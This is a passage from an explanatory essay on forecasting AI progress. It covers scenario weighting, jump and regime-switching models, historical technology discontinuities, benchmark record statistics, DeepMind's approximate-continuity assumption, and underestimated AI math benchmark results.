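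Individual weights varied widely. Among the AI professionals, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ran from 16.5% to 60%. In the index example, moving that much weight from the trend to the fast scenario would raise the three-year mean by 9 points. But for long-run economic outcomes, Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Asking only for overall forecasts could not have separated these two sources of disagreement.

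The same formula can combine forecasters' distributions, with one distribution per forecaster instead of one per scenario. For growth up to 2030 under rapid progress, averaging the economists' distributions gives an 80% interval from 1.2% to 6.4%. Taking the median of their 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles gives 1.2% to 5.5%. The first interval is wider because it includes the economists' disagreement. The researchers used the medians for their main results, citing evidence that these may be more accurate.

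A small team can also set weights by discussion. appliedAI's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German institute's three-year outlook, gives 5% to a plateau in AI capabilities, 50% to progress at the recent pace and 45% to acceleration. The team assessed four drivers of progress: model design and training, autonomous agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. They combined these assessments by what they call structured judgement, without a formula.

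The outlook also lists events that would make the team reconsider. A METR time horizon above 24 hours would shift weight towards acceleration, and a serious accident that led regulators to halt frontier development would shift it towards a plateau. The team promises to review the evidence within two weeks and to publish any change of more than five percentage points.

The list gives only the direction of each shift. To calculate the size, the team would have to state in advance how likely each event is in each scenario. Suppose they thought a 24-hour time horizon within a year had a 90% chance under acceleration, 45% at the recent pace and 5% in a plateau. Reaching it in that time should then raise their probability of the acceleration scenario from 45% to 64%. Recording these numbers beforehand makes it harder to overreact to an impressive release or to explain it away.

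### Conditional forecasts

Suppose the forecaster reports the index only on condition that there is no halt. The remaining weights, 52% and 38%, become 58% and 42% so that they add up to 100%, and the three-year mean rises from 31.2 to 32.9. The difference is small here because the halt is short and unlikely, but quoting 32.9 without the condition overstates expected progress. To recover the overall forecast, a reader also needs the probability of a halt and a forecast of the index if one occurs.

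Many forecasts leave such conditions implicit, but the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues states explicitly that it largely assumes investment and improvement will continue on their current course, although perhaps at varying speeds. It lists several things that could end this trend, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash and new regulation, but does not develop that scenario in detail.

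A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition fails, so a vague condition lets forecasters excuse a miss. Someone who predicts a score of 180 "barring major disruption" can decide afterwards that almost any bad year was a major disruption. A useful condition is therefore one that people can check without knowing whether the forecast was right, such as "no government orders a halt of more than three months".

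Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, such as how the timeline for AGI would change under a different investment policy. They argue that officials who are told only that an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether their own actions would change that chance.

A conditional forecast does not necessarily measure the effect of an action. Governments might be most likely to order a halt when progress is alarmingly fast. Halts would then tend to occur during periods of rapid progress, and a naive comparison of years with and without a halt could make halts appear to speed up AI. Karger's team gives a similar warning about its own results. For 2050, the economists expected 59.2% of American adults to be in the labour force after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. The gap corresponds to about 11 million people, but AI may not account for all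 of it, because worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from the others in other ways too.

### How mixtures go wrong

#### Missing scenarios

A scenario with zero weight stays at zero whatever the data. Suppose the index gains 30 points in the first year, twice as much as even the fast scenario implies. A measurement this large has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance in the fast scenario, but it is far less likely in the other two, so the update gives the fast scenario more than 99.9% of the weight. Bayes' theorem compares the scenarios only with each other, so a forecaster cannot tell from the weights that all of them have failed.

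To guard against this, a forecaster can reserve some weight for "something else". Suppose this scenario gets 5% and a wide distribution for the first-year gain, with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 20. After a gain of 30 points, its weight rises to 95%, a sign that the forecaster should look for a new explanation. After a gain of 14 points, its weight falls to about 2%, so the precaution has little effect in an ordinary year.

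Published sets of scenarios usually leave out some plausible futures, and Hobbs and colleagues state that their four scenarios do. AI could, for example, advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

#### Vivid stories

Each detail added to a scenario lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has a probability of about 11%. Yet people often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. This is a risk with any detailed narrative, including AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research. It helps if forecasters first assign a probability to a broad class of futures, then treat the narrative as one example from that class.

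The way people choose scenarios for publication adds to the problem, because a set chosen for diversity will contain extreme futures whether or not they are likely. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that officials first drew up in 2023. They combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, into 32 possible futures and removed the incoherent ones. Experts then voted on a shortlist of 13 to find the five most diverse and informative.

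*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They began with nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. They left out any future in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because, according to the Centre, misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a sensible way to choose exercises for officials, but it makes the number of scenarios that end badly very weak evidence of how likely a bad ending is.

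#### Linked shocks

Forecasters often multiply the probabilities of separate shocks, which is correct only if the shocks are independent. The Centre for Future Generations describes shocks that are not independent. If China cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, this could start a global economic crisis, slow the growth of computing power and make an AI arms race more likely.

Suppose a chip cutoff and a global recession each have a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But if a cutoff would raise the chance of a recession to 60%, the chance of both is 6%. A forecaster who assumed independence would then underestimate the chance of both by a factor of six, even with the correct probability for each event.

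This mistake may affect appliedAI's 5% for a plateau. One of its arguments for the low figure is that all four drivers would have to reverse at the same time. That would be strong evidence if the drivers failed independently, but appliedAI also says that they depend on each other and that only an external shock could plausibly cause a plateau. A chip shortage or a regulatory halt could hit all four at once. The probability of a plateau should therefore be at least as high as the probability of a shock large enough to do this, however well each driver is doing now.

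### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The official exercises decline to assign likelihoods to their scenarios. The OECD paper cites uncertainty about future progress and finds the evidence too weak to rule out any of its four scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside its scope. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but decided against it, so that readers would think about each future and the decisions that lead to it.

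Sarma and colleagues argue that planners shouldn't spend their time debating precise probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be serious. Sarma and colleagues think planners should likewise choose AI scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle. They add that planners who focus on probabilities can be tempted to prepare only for the comfortable future that seems most likely.

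Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also difficult when the reader can change the outcome. The British scenarios assume that the UK government doesn't intervene, so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for one of these scenarios would be conditional on the government doing nothing, but officials presumably plan to act.

These are good reasons to leave probabilities out of a planning exercise, but weaker reasons to think that nobody should estimate them. Calling a scenario plausible already implies that its probability is above some minimum, and leaving that minimum unstated makes the claim harder to check. Readers of an unweighted set will also supply their own weights. For example, someone who treats the OECD's four scenarios as equally likely assigns a 50% probability to progress either stalling or accelerating. The experts the OECD consulted mostly described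 performance levels that matched the two middle scenarios, though they considered a wide range plausible.

Rough weights are often enough for a decision. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million in the fast scenario, it saves money on average whenever that scenario's probability is above 5%. Two officials who estimate the probability at 10% and 40% can both approve the precaution without settling their disagreement. They would need better estimates to decide how to divide a limited budget between preparing for fast progress and preparing for a plateau.

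Deep uncertainty is a reason to keep the weights rough and to reserve some for futures that nobody has thought of. Rough weights are still useful because they can be updated on evidence, as the change from 38% to 69% shows. A quantitative forecast also needs weights, because without them there is no overall distribution to publish or score.

A forecaster may need to regroup an existing set of scenarios before assigning weights to them. The five British scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the real future could combine several of them or move from one to another. But they fall into three groups by how capable AI is in 2030: better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks, equal to most people at most tasks, or better than experts at virtually all tasks. These groups barely overlap, so a forecaster could weight them and combine them into a mixture.

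### The three kinds of model compared

Forecasters can also combine the methods. A scenario in which governments leave AI unregulated might include a jump process for surprise releases, while a scenario with heavy regulation might have slower progress and fewer jumps. The table compares the methods when used separately.

| | Jump process | Regime switching | Scenario mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it represents** | Sudden gains or losses at random times, with the same pace afterwards | Changes of pace, which may be permanent or reversible | A few distinct futures, including events that have never happened |
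| **Data it needs** | Enough past jumps to estimate how often they come and how large they are | A long record with several changes of pace | No minimum, but each scenario needs a weight and a forecast, often from judgement |
| **How it updates** | A jump moves the current level and raises the estimated rate of jumps; quiet periods lower the rate | Each new reading changes the probability of being in each state | Each new reading moves weight towards the scenarios in which it was most likely |
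| **How it fails** | It treats a change of pace as a one-time jump, or misses that one shock can trigger another | It treats a one-time jump as a change of pace, or relies on switching rates estimated from one or two cases | It omits the future that happens, gives vivid stories too much weight, or treats linked shocks as independent |

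## How often jumps occur: technology histories and benchmark records

A jump process requires estimates of how often jumps occur and how large they are. The ECI record is too short to estimate either, so researchers have used longer histories of other technologies and large collections of AI benchmarks.

### Measuring a jump in years

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts kept expanding until 2020, looked for sudden gains in the history of ships, bridges, explosives, superconductors and other technologies. The aim was to find a base rate to use for AI.

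To compare such different things, they measured every jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. At that rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but only five have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. The team recorded every jump of at least 10 years and classed those of 100 years or more as *large*. They called a jump *robust* if they judged by eye that it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

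The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The steamship SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that steeper curve is the right one, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

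### The counts

AI Impacts studied 38 trends.

| | Jumps, counted separately in each trend | Events | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 63 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Robust and 100 years or more | 14 | 10 | 12 |

Grace's summary post, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), reports 63 events that caused jumps, ten of them large and robust. The project's main page reports the same events but also counts the jumps in each trend separately. Because one event can cause jumps in several trends, this gives higher totals of 88 jumps, 14 of them large and robust. Among the ten large robust events, the Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, for different measures of structure height. The Great Eastern counts twice, for different measures of ship size, and so does the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for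 the speed of passengers and of military payloads. The other seven events count once each: two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The post also mentions 37 trends in its opening but 38 in its summary, so the 37 is probably a slip.

An average trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or one in a thousand years, but such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and accounted for 14% of all progress. The yearly rate is so low partly because some series cover thousands of years in which little happened. The other two figures are more useful for AI, where one year can bring many new records. For a similar reason, Davidson counted research effort as well as calendar years when estimating the arrival of AGI.

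AI Impacts' earlier page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, called the base rate "extremely low" when the group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the longer search, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common.

### Do these rates apply to AI?

AI Impacts looked for trends that someone suspected had jumped, and offered a bounty for suggestions. Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one large robust jump, but the team says this is at best an upper bound for technology in general.

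A rougher survey reduced this bias by starting from a list compiled for another purpose. Its author took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big. The author guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust jump, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%. This is a quarter of AI Impacts' figure, but it rests on one person's impressions.

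The lower figure isn't obviously the better one for AI, because many people suspect AI of being prone to jumps, and trends entered AI Impacts' sample because of that same suspicion.

#### Slow trends make jumps look larger

Before 1945, explosives took about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight. Nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best chemical explosives, which the AI Impacts survey counts as a jump of about 7,000 years. If explosives had been doubling in power every four months, the same improvement would have put them less than four years ahead of the trend, and the survey would not have recorded it.

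AI progress is about that fast. OpenAI's o1 was roughly a year and a half ahead of the old ECI trend. To be ten years ahead, it would have had to score 60 points above the trend, three times the gap between o1 and Claude Fable 5, which was released 18 months later. The survey is therefore evidence about enormous leaps, such as a sudden arrival of AGI, but provides almost no information about how often to expect a shock of o1's size.

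For the same reason, it means little that the survey's two AI trends had no ten-year jump. One was the rating of chess programs, where the most striking departure was about four years. The other was image recognition up to AlexNet, the neural network that won a major contest in 2012, with only two years of earlier results.

The survey measures jumps in years, which matter to people who have to prepare because a technology that arrives 20 years early leaves them 20 fewer years to do so. But jump sizes in a jump process for the ECI must be in points, and a forecaster can't convert the survey's years into points without returning to the original data.

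#### Spending, thresholds and hindsight

Some of the jumps came from a decision to spend far more than anyone had before. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. The Great Eastern seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea, and it ran at a loss for years. The superconductor of 1987, by contrast, followed the discovery of a new class of materials.

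Forecasters can often see spending rise before the results appear. A forecast based on effective compute already includes that rise, so adding jumps that past spending caused would count the effect of spending twice. But budgets can also rise without warning, and a forecast for a particular date has to allow for the jumps this could cause.

Other jumps were predictable because they depended on a threshold. Planes had been getting faster and flying farther for 16 years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping. Once one could, the record speed for a crossing rose to about four times that of the fastest ocean liner. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles. Scores on a benchmark whose tasks each require several skills might jump in the same way, staying near zero until the weakest skill is good enough.

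Some critics reject the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archives and hindsight a researcher can find a smooth curve behind almost any event, including ones that surprised nearly everyone. This is a good reason to distinguish level jumps from news shocks, because a technology can improve steadily and still shock people who weren't following it.

The survey's most useful result for AI may be that jumps were concentrated in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. These features accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps but only 16 of the 38 trends. The six product trends that came closer to a product's overall purpose had two jumps in total, neither large. By analogy, jumps should be more common on a narrow benchmark than on a broad index such as the ECI.

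### Does the old pace return?

In a jump process, progress continues at its old pace after each jump. Grace's data cast doubt on this assumption. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, in 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and afterwards it rose by 129 a year.

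In the worked example, the year of a surprise gave almost no evidence about whether it was a jump or a change of pace. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes of pace as a quick observation that needs checking. It is a reason to start with odds that favour a change of pace, but it doesn't establish how strongly. Of the 20 trends with jumps, 14 had a new pace that began at one of them, but those could be as few as 14 of the 88 jumps. Sparse data also make the two harder to tell apart, because several years of faster growth can show up as one large step.

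Electronic components show a different pattern, with improvement often concentrated in a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million product records from distributors' catalogues to follow 29 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They defined the frontier as roughly the best 1% of products and counted an advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26% from one observation to the next. Runs of consecutive advances lasted only one year in 77.8% of cases. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the improvement on average.

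The second figure overstates the apparent pattern of jumps followed by pauses, because M'Hamdi and Jeong chose each period for the large gain in its first year and set no such condition for the other two years. Even if each year's gain were independent of the previous year's, the first year would tend to supply most of the improvement.

They also tried to predict advances, using a larger set of 204 measures. Adding 20 market indicators, such as the range of products on sale and competition between manufacturers, did not improve forecasts based on the frontier's own history.

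### The size of records on AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks provide more direct evidence. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) fitted a curve to 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, using data up to November 2021. They had first fitted a similar curve to records in speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and found that each new record tends to be a smaller improvement than the last.

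They measured each record by its error rate R and converted this to *log-odds*, L = log(R / (1 − R)). On this scale, a fall in errors from 2% to 1% counts for about as much as one from 4% to 2%. If L(t) is the value at the t-th record, their model of the next improvement is

log(L(t) − L(t+1)) = α + β × log(t) + noise.

Here α sets the size of the first improvement and varies between benchmarks, while β controls how quickly improvements shrink. The averages were α = −1.545 and β = −0.573. The typical first improvement is e^(−1.545) = 0.21, enough to cut an error rate of 20% to 16.8%. The typical tenth improvement is 0.06, which would cut the same error rate only to 19.1%.

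Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by leaving out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it from the earlier ones. The model's mean error was 16.9%, on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change. The gain is real, but the baseline was weak because the test included only improvements, so a forecast of no change was always wrong. The model also predicts only how large the next record will be, not when it will come.

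#### Ten times the usual size

The noise term determines how often a record is far larger than expected. Its standard deviation is about 1 in natural logarithms, so roughly one improvement in fifty should be at least e² ≈ 7.4 times its typical size. About 2% of the model's actual errors are that large, which is consistent with this estimate. Erdil and Sevilla summarise the result as a tenfold improvement about once in fifty, though the fitted standard deviation of 1.08 implies one in 60 for a full factor of ten.

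This is a rate per record, so a forecaster has to multiply it by the number of records a year to get an annual rate. On a benchmark with five records a year, a tenfold improvement should occur about once a decade. But the whole dataset should contain about 30 such improvements, so anyone who follows many benchmarks will see them regularly.

A famous jump came after their data ended. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024. In log-odds, this gain is 13 times the typical first improvement. After allowing for differences between benchmarks, the 2023 model puts the chance of a first improvement at least this large at about 1 in 70. Such a jump is rare but well within what the model allows, especially since people remember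 this benchmark partly because of the jump.

There is also newer evidence that gains shrink as records accumulate. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. The first ten of its 91 recorded improvements supplied 43% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. That share falls between the 32% implied by Erdil and Sevilla's average curve for AI benchmarks and the 53% implied by their curve for video games.

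### Why regime switching did not work on these records

Erdil and Sevilla noticed that speedrunning records for some video games had clear breaks, where slow progress suddenly became faster. They tried to model the records with hidden Markov models, which include Hamilton's regime-switching model. Properly fitted models tended to become deterministic, meaning that the hidden state followed a fixed path instead of moving at random. The results also depended strongly on the assumed rule for how the state moves. A simple regression predicted the records at least as well.

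The likely cause is that the data contained too few breaks. Erdil and Sevilla had 25 series with at least 50 records each, but only a few contained a break and none seemed to contain two. Series that switch at most once can't show how often switches happen. And if a smooth curve already explains most of the data, adding random switching can explain little more. The AI benchmarks were even less suitable, with fewer than four improvements each on average and 13 at most.

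Noise may also hide some breaks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes experiments on artificial data in which AI ability suddenly starts to improve two, four or eight times as fast. Raising the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made the acceleration take 4.1 times as long to detect, on average. Short, noisy records will therefore tend to show fewer breaks than actually occurred.

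### Records come in clusters

The basic jump process also assumes that jumps arrive independently at a constant rate. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, tested this assumption for records of any size. Their data cover 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, from superconductors to Formula 1, and include 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks.

The assumption of a constant rate failed in every domain. Most records came in bursts, separated by long periods without any. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one tended to take. The total number of records was also far less predictable than a constant rate implies. Under a constant rate, quadrupling the expected number of records only doubles the standard deviation. In the data, the standard deviation grew roughly in proportion to the expected number, so it would roughly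 quadruple.

Yin and Wang explain the bursts with a model in which some people try a completely new solution, while others change one component of the best existing one. Each success leads to work on the next component, where there is again room for improvement, so one record makes others more likely for a while.

Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain at least part of the pattern more simply. Suppose every task has its own constant rate of new records, but some tasks are much easier than others. If researchers pool the tasks, those with long past waits will mostly be the hard ones, and their future waits will be long too. Under both explanations, a forecaster should raise the estimated rate after several recent records and lower it after a quiet period. If one record triggers others, though, the rate should fall again when the burst ends, whereas it should stay high if the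 task is simply easy.

Yin and Wang measure waits in attempts, not months. If attempts on a problem double each year, a long wait in their data could be short in calendar time. The rate of new records also seems to depend on who can see the best solution. In one series of programming contests, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in periods when everyone could see it as in periods when it was hidden.

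### DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), depends on jumps being rare. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will improve fairly smoothly as computation, research effort and data increase. If so, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models before models become much more capable.

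The assumption of approximate continuity does not apply to progress over calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, abilities might jump within months, but the amount of research would jump too. Approximate continuity could therefore hold even if every forecast by date failed. The plan also allows for some surprises, provided they are infrequent, confined to narrow abilities, and not so large that a model goes from incapable to reliable in one step.

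#### Many small contributions

Shah and colleagues argue that when thousands of researchers work on a problem, they divide it into many parts. If all the parts are necessary, a breakthrough in one is held back by the others. If the parts can replace each other, total progress is a sum of many contributions, which varies less than any one of them. They support this with AI Impacts' survey, which is fair evidence against leaps equal to a century of progress but weak evidence against smaller ones, as the ECI example showed.

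Progress in AI methods may also be less evenly spread than this argument suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains in training efficiency, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computation, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. In small models, all the innovations tested together improved efficiency by a factor of about 8. The paper extrapolates that at 2023 levels of computation, the switch to the Transformer alone improved it by a factor of 352. Although the Transformer was a single innovation, its benefits grew with computation, so much of its effect would appear in a forecast of effective compute as a change in the growth rate rather than a jump.

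#### Smooth averages

Broad measures of ability have been fairly predictable. Shah and colleagues cite one study that predicted scores on large collections of tasks to within 20 percentage points when training computation increased tenfold. Another predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth as much computation.

Such studies mostly cover what happens when developers extend existing methods. They are less informative about new methods, such as the new way of training and using models that produced o1's departure from the ECI trend. Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different training technique could produce a jump, but consider it unlikely.

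#### Jumps on single tasks

Sudden gains on individual tasks are common enough to have a name, *emergence*, but Shah and colleagues argue that they rarely exceed 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to more than 90% correct, and their two examples each involved roughly ten times as much training computation. FrontierMath's rise of 23 points is well below 50.

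Some emergence comes from how people score a task. Suppose a model must get ten digits right to earn a point. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 99%, the share of perfect answers rises from 11% to 90%. Scoring each digit separately would show a modest improvement. But Shah and colleagues concede that researchers often find the smoother measure only afterwards, and that users may care about the perfect answers.

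Chance in training can have a similar effect. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments on small models trained to add numbers, in which some training runs at a given size succeeded and others failed. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The most common result switches from failure to success, although the success rate has risen by only 20 percentage points. A forecaster who sees one run at each size will often see a jump.

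The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that specific abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are. In one of its examples, models improved sharply at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step.

#### Reasons to expect something new

Past rates would be a poor guide if AGI were unlike earlier technologies. AI Impacts reviewed arguments for such a difference and found them weak. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few caused large jumps. Another is that developers can copy a finished AI system almost without limit. But this is true of all software, and each new program usually replaces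 one that is only slightly worse.

Shah and colleagues take thresholds most seriously. A model might, for example, begin to reason coherently enough to gain many abilities at once. They expect the effect to be small, because thresholds are common in other fields, yet large jumps in those fields are rare. They are more worried about new ways of using existing models. If someone outside a lab found a technique that greatly improved models already on the market, users everywhere would gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

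## Surprise results in mathematics, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, most quantitative forecasts of AI's mathematical ability have been too low. The errors had different causes, and wider tails would have helped much more with some than with others.

### Steinhardt's contest

In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best score on each of four AI benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The contestants' combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, with most of the probability between 5% and 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that many contestants thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

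On 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for, Google reported that Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, had scored 50.3%.

The score was far outside the contestants' 90% interval. If that interval ran from 5% to 20%, the chance of such a score on a bell curve would be less than one in a trillion. Hardly anyone would have bet at those odds, and the forecasts may have been so narrow partly because of the contest site, Hypermind. A contestant who commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) recalled that the site had capped the width of the curves people could enter. But forecasters without a cap were too low as well. Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a forecast for 2026, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the record would be above 50% by then.

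#### A level jump

A poor choice of scale doesn't explain this miss. The natural scale for a test score is the log-odds of a correct answer, where 50% is 0. The contestants' forecasts for the four years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, or −1.9, −1.3, −0.8 and 0.1 in log-odds, which is close to a straight line. The contestants expected a gain of 0.7 in the first year, but the actual gain, from Minerva, was 2.6.

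The following year the record rose to 69.6%, a gain of 0.8, where the contestants had expected 0.6. A huge gain followed by one near the expected pace fits a level jump, at least over two years.

Past benchmark records give a base rate for jumps of this size. Minerva's gain was about 12 times the typical first improvement in Erdil and Sevilla's records. That is almost as large as o3's later gain on FrontierMath, which has a probability of about 1 in 70 under their model. Most of those records already existed in 2021. There was also a precedent by then, since the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

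Suppose a contestant had kept the narrow bell curve but added a 1 in 70 chance of a jump to 50% or more. The logarithmic score for the event that happened would have improved from about −37 to −4.3. In a year without a jump, the addition would have lowered the score by 0.014.

The record was still about 7% until Minerva, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if it had come due a day earlier. A better forecast would have had one peak near 7%, in case nobody made a serious attempt that year, and a long, low hump at higher scores. The contestants put most of their probability between the two.

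### Forecasting after the jump

In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the contestants expected more than 50% by 2025. In July 2022, after a model had already reached that score, he registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He started from the new level and listed ways to improve on it. The largest version of Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion, so further gains from size alone looked expensive. He found it easy to imagine that the improvements he listed would add another 14 points in total.

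The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The result on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. His forecast was therefore slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts this as another year of underestimation. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well.

Raising the whole line to the new level is the right correction after a level jump, and here it worked without requiring foresight about methods. Steinhardt later found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that future models would train on more data. He concluded that forecasters should allow for "other" sources.

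Some forecasters corrected too little. In August 2022 the Hypermind contestants expected a score of 72.5% on MMLU, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%. The actual score was again far outside their distribution. In a larger tournament that year, superforecasters initially put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above Minerva's recent score. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and adds that some may have run out of time.

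The same tournament shows that a slightly wider upper tail can make a forecast appear much better calibrated a year later. The AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and Steinhardt's was 80.7%. Their 95th percentiles were 95% and 97.5%, respectively. A year later, Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's. For a calibrated forecaster, that chance should be 5%. The 2024 result was not yet known, so this comparison is with a later forecast, which had an extra year of data.

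### FrontierMath

By 2025 MATH was too easy, so forecasters turned to FrontierMath. Its Tier 1 to 3 problems range from very hard undergraduate questions to ones that need a specialist, and they typically take an expert hours or days.

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute put the benchmark to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy researchers. It also surveyed superforecasters and the public. Epoch AI's tests then had the record at 19%. The forecasts appear in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*:

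| End of | Experts' median | Experts' 25th–75th percentiles | Public's median | Record score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% | 41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% | |

Each percentile is the median of the values that individual experts gave for it. The first forecast was low but reasonable. The other two had failed by September 2026, when the record had already passed the experts' 75th percentile for the end of 2030.

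#### Equal steps on a curve

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Todd recalls being more bullish than most. His 2030 forecast fits that recollection, but his 2026 forecast was lower than the experts' medians imply, since interpolating between them would give somewhere above 40% for the end of 2026.

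One of his two diagnoses is that he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a log curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

A score cannot keep doubling as it approaches 100%, so for higher scores it's better to double the odds. This raises a score from 2% to 3.9%, from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67% and from 90% to 95%. The same amount of progress adds about 2 points to a score of 2%, 17 to a score of 50% and 5 to a score of 90%.

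According to Murphy and colleagues, the FrontierMath record rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. Over the next 13 months it rose to 94%. Measured in percentage points, progress was more than twice as fast in the second period, with a gain of 65 points in 13 months compared with 28 in 14. Measured in log-odds, the two gains were nearly equal, at 3.7 and 3.6.

On the same scale, the experts' medians imply a sudden slowdown. They rise by only 1.0 in total from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, and by another 0.9 over the next three years. In percentage points, these forecasts look like substantial progress, at 12 points a year and then 7.

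Some panelists correctly predicted the shape of the curve. One expected gains to speed up as scores approached 50%, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Another pointed out that scores on the MATH benchmark had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. Panelists with low forecasts often used the S-curve too, but thought that its fastest part was over. With the score at 19%, the fastest part was still ahead, unless the curve was going to level off far below 100%.

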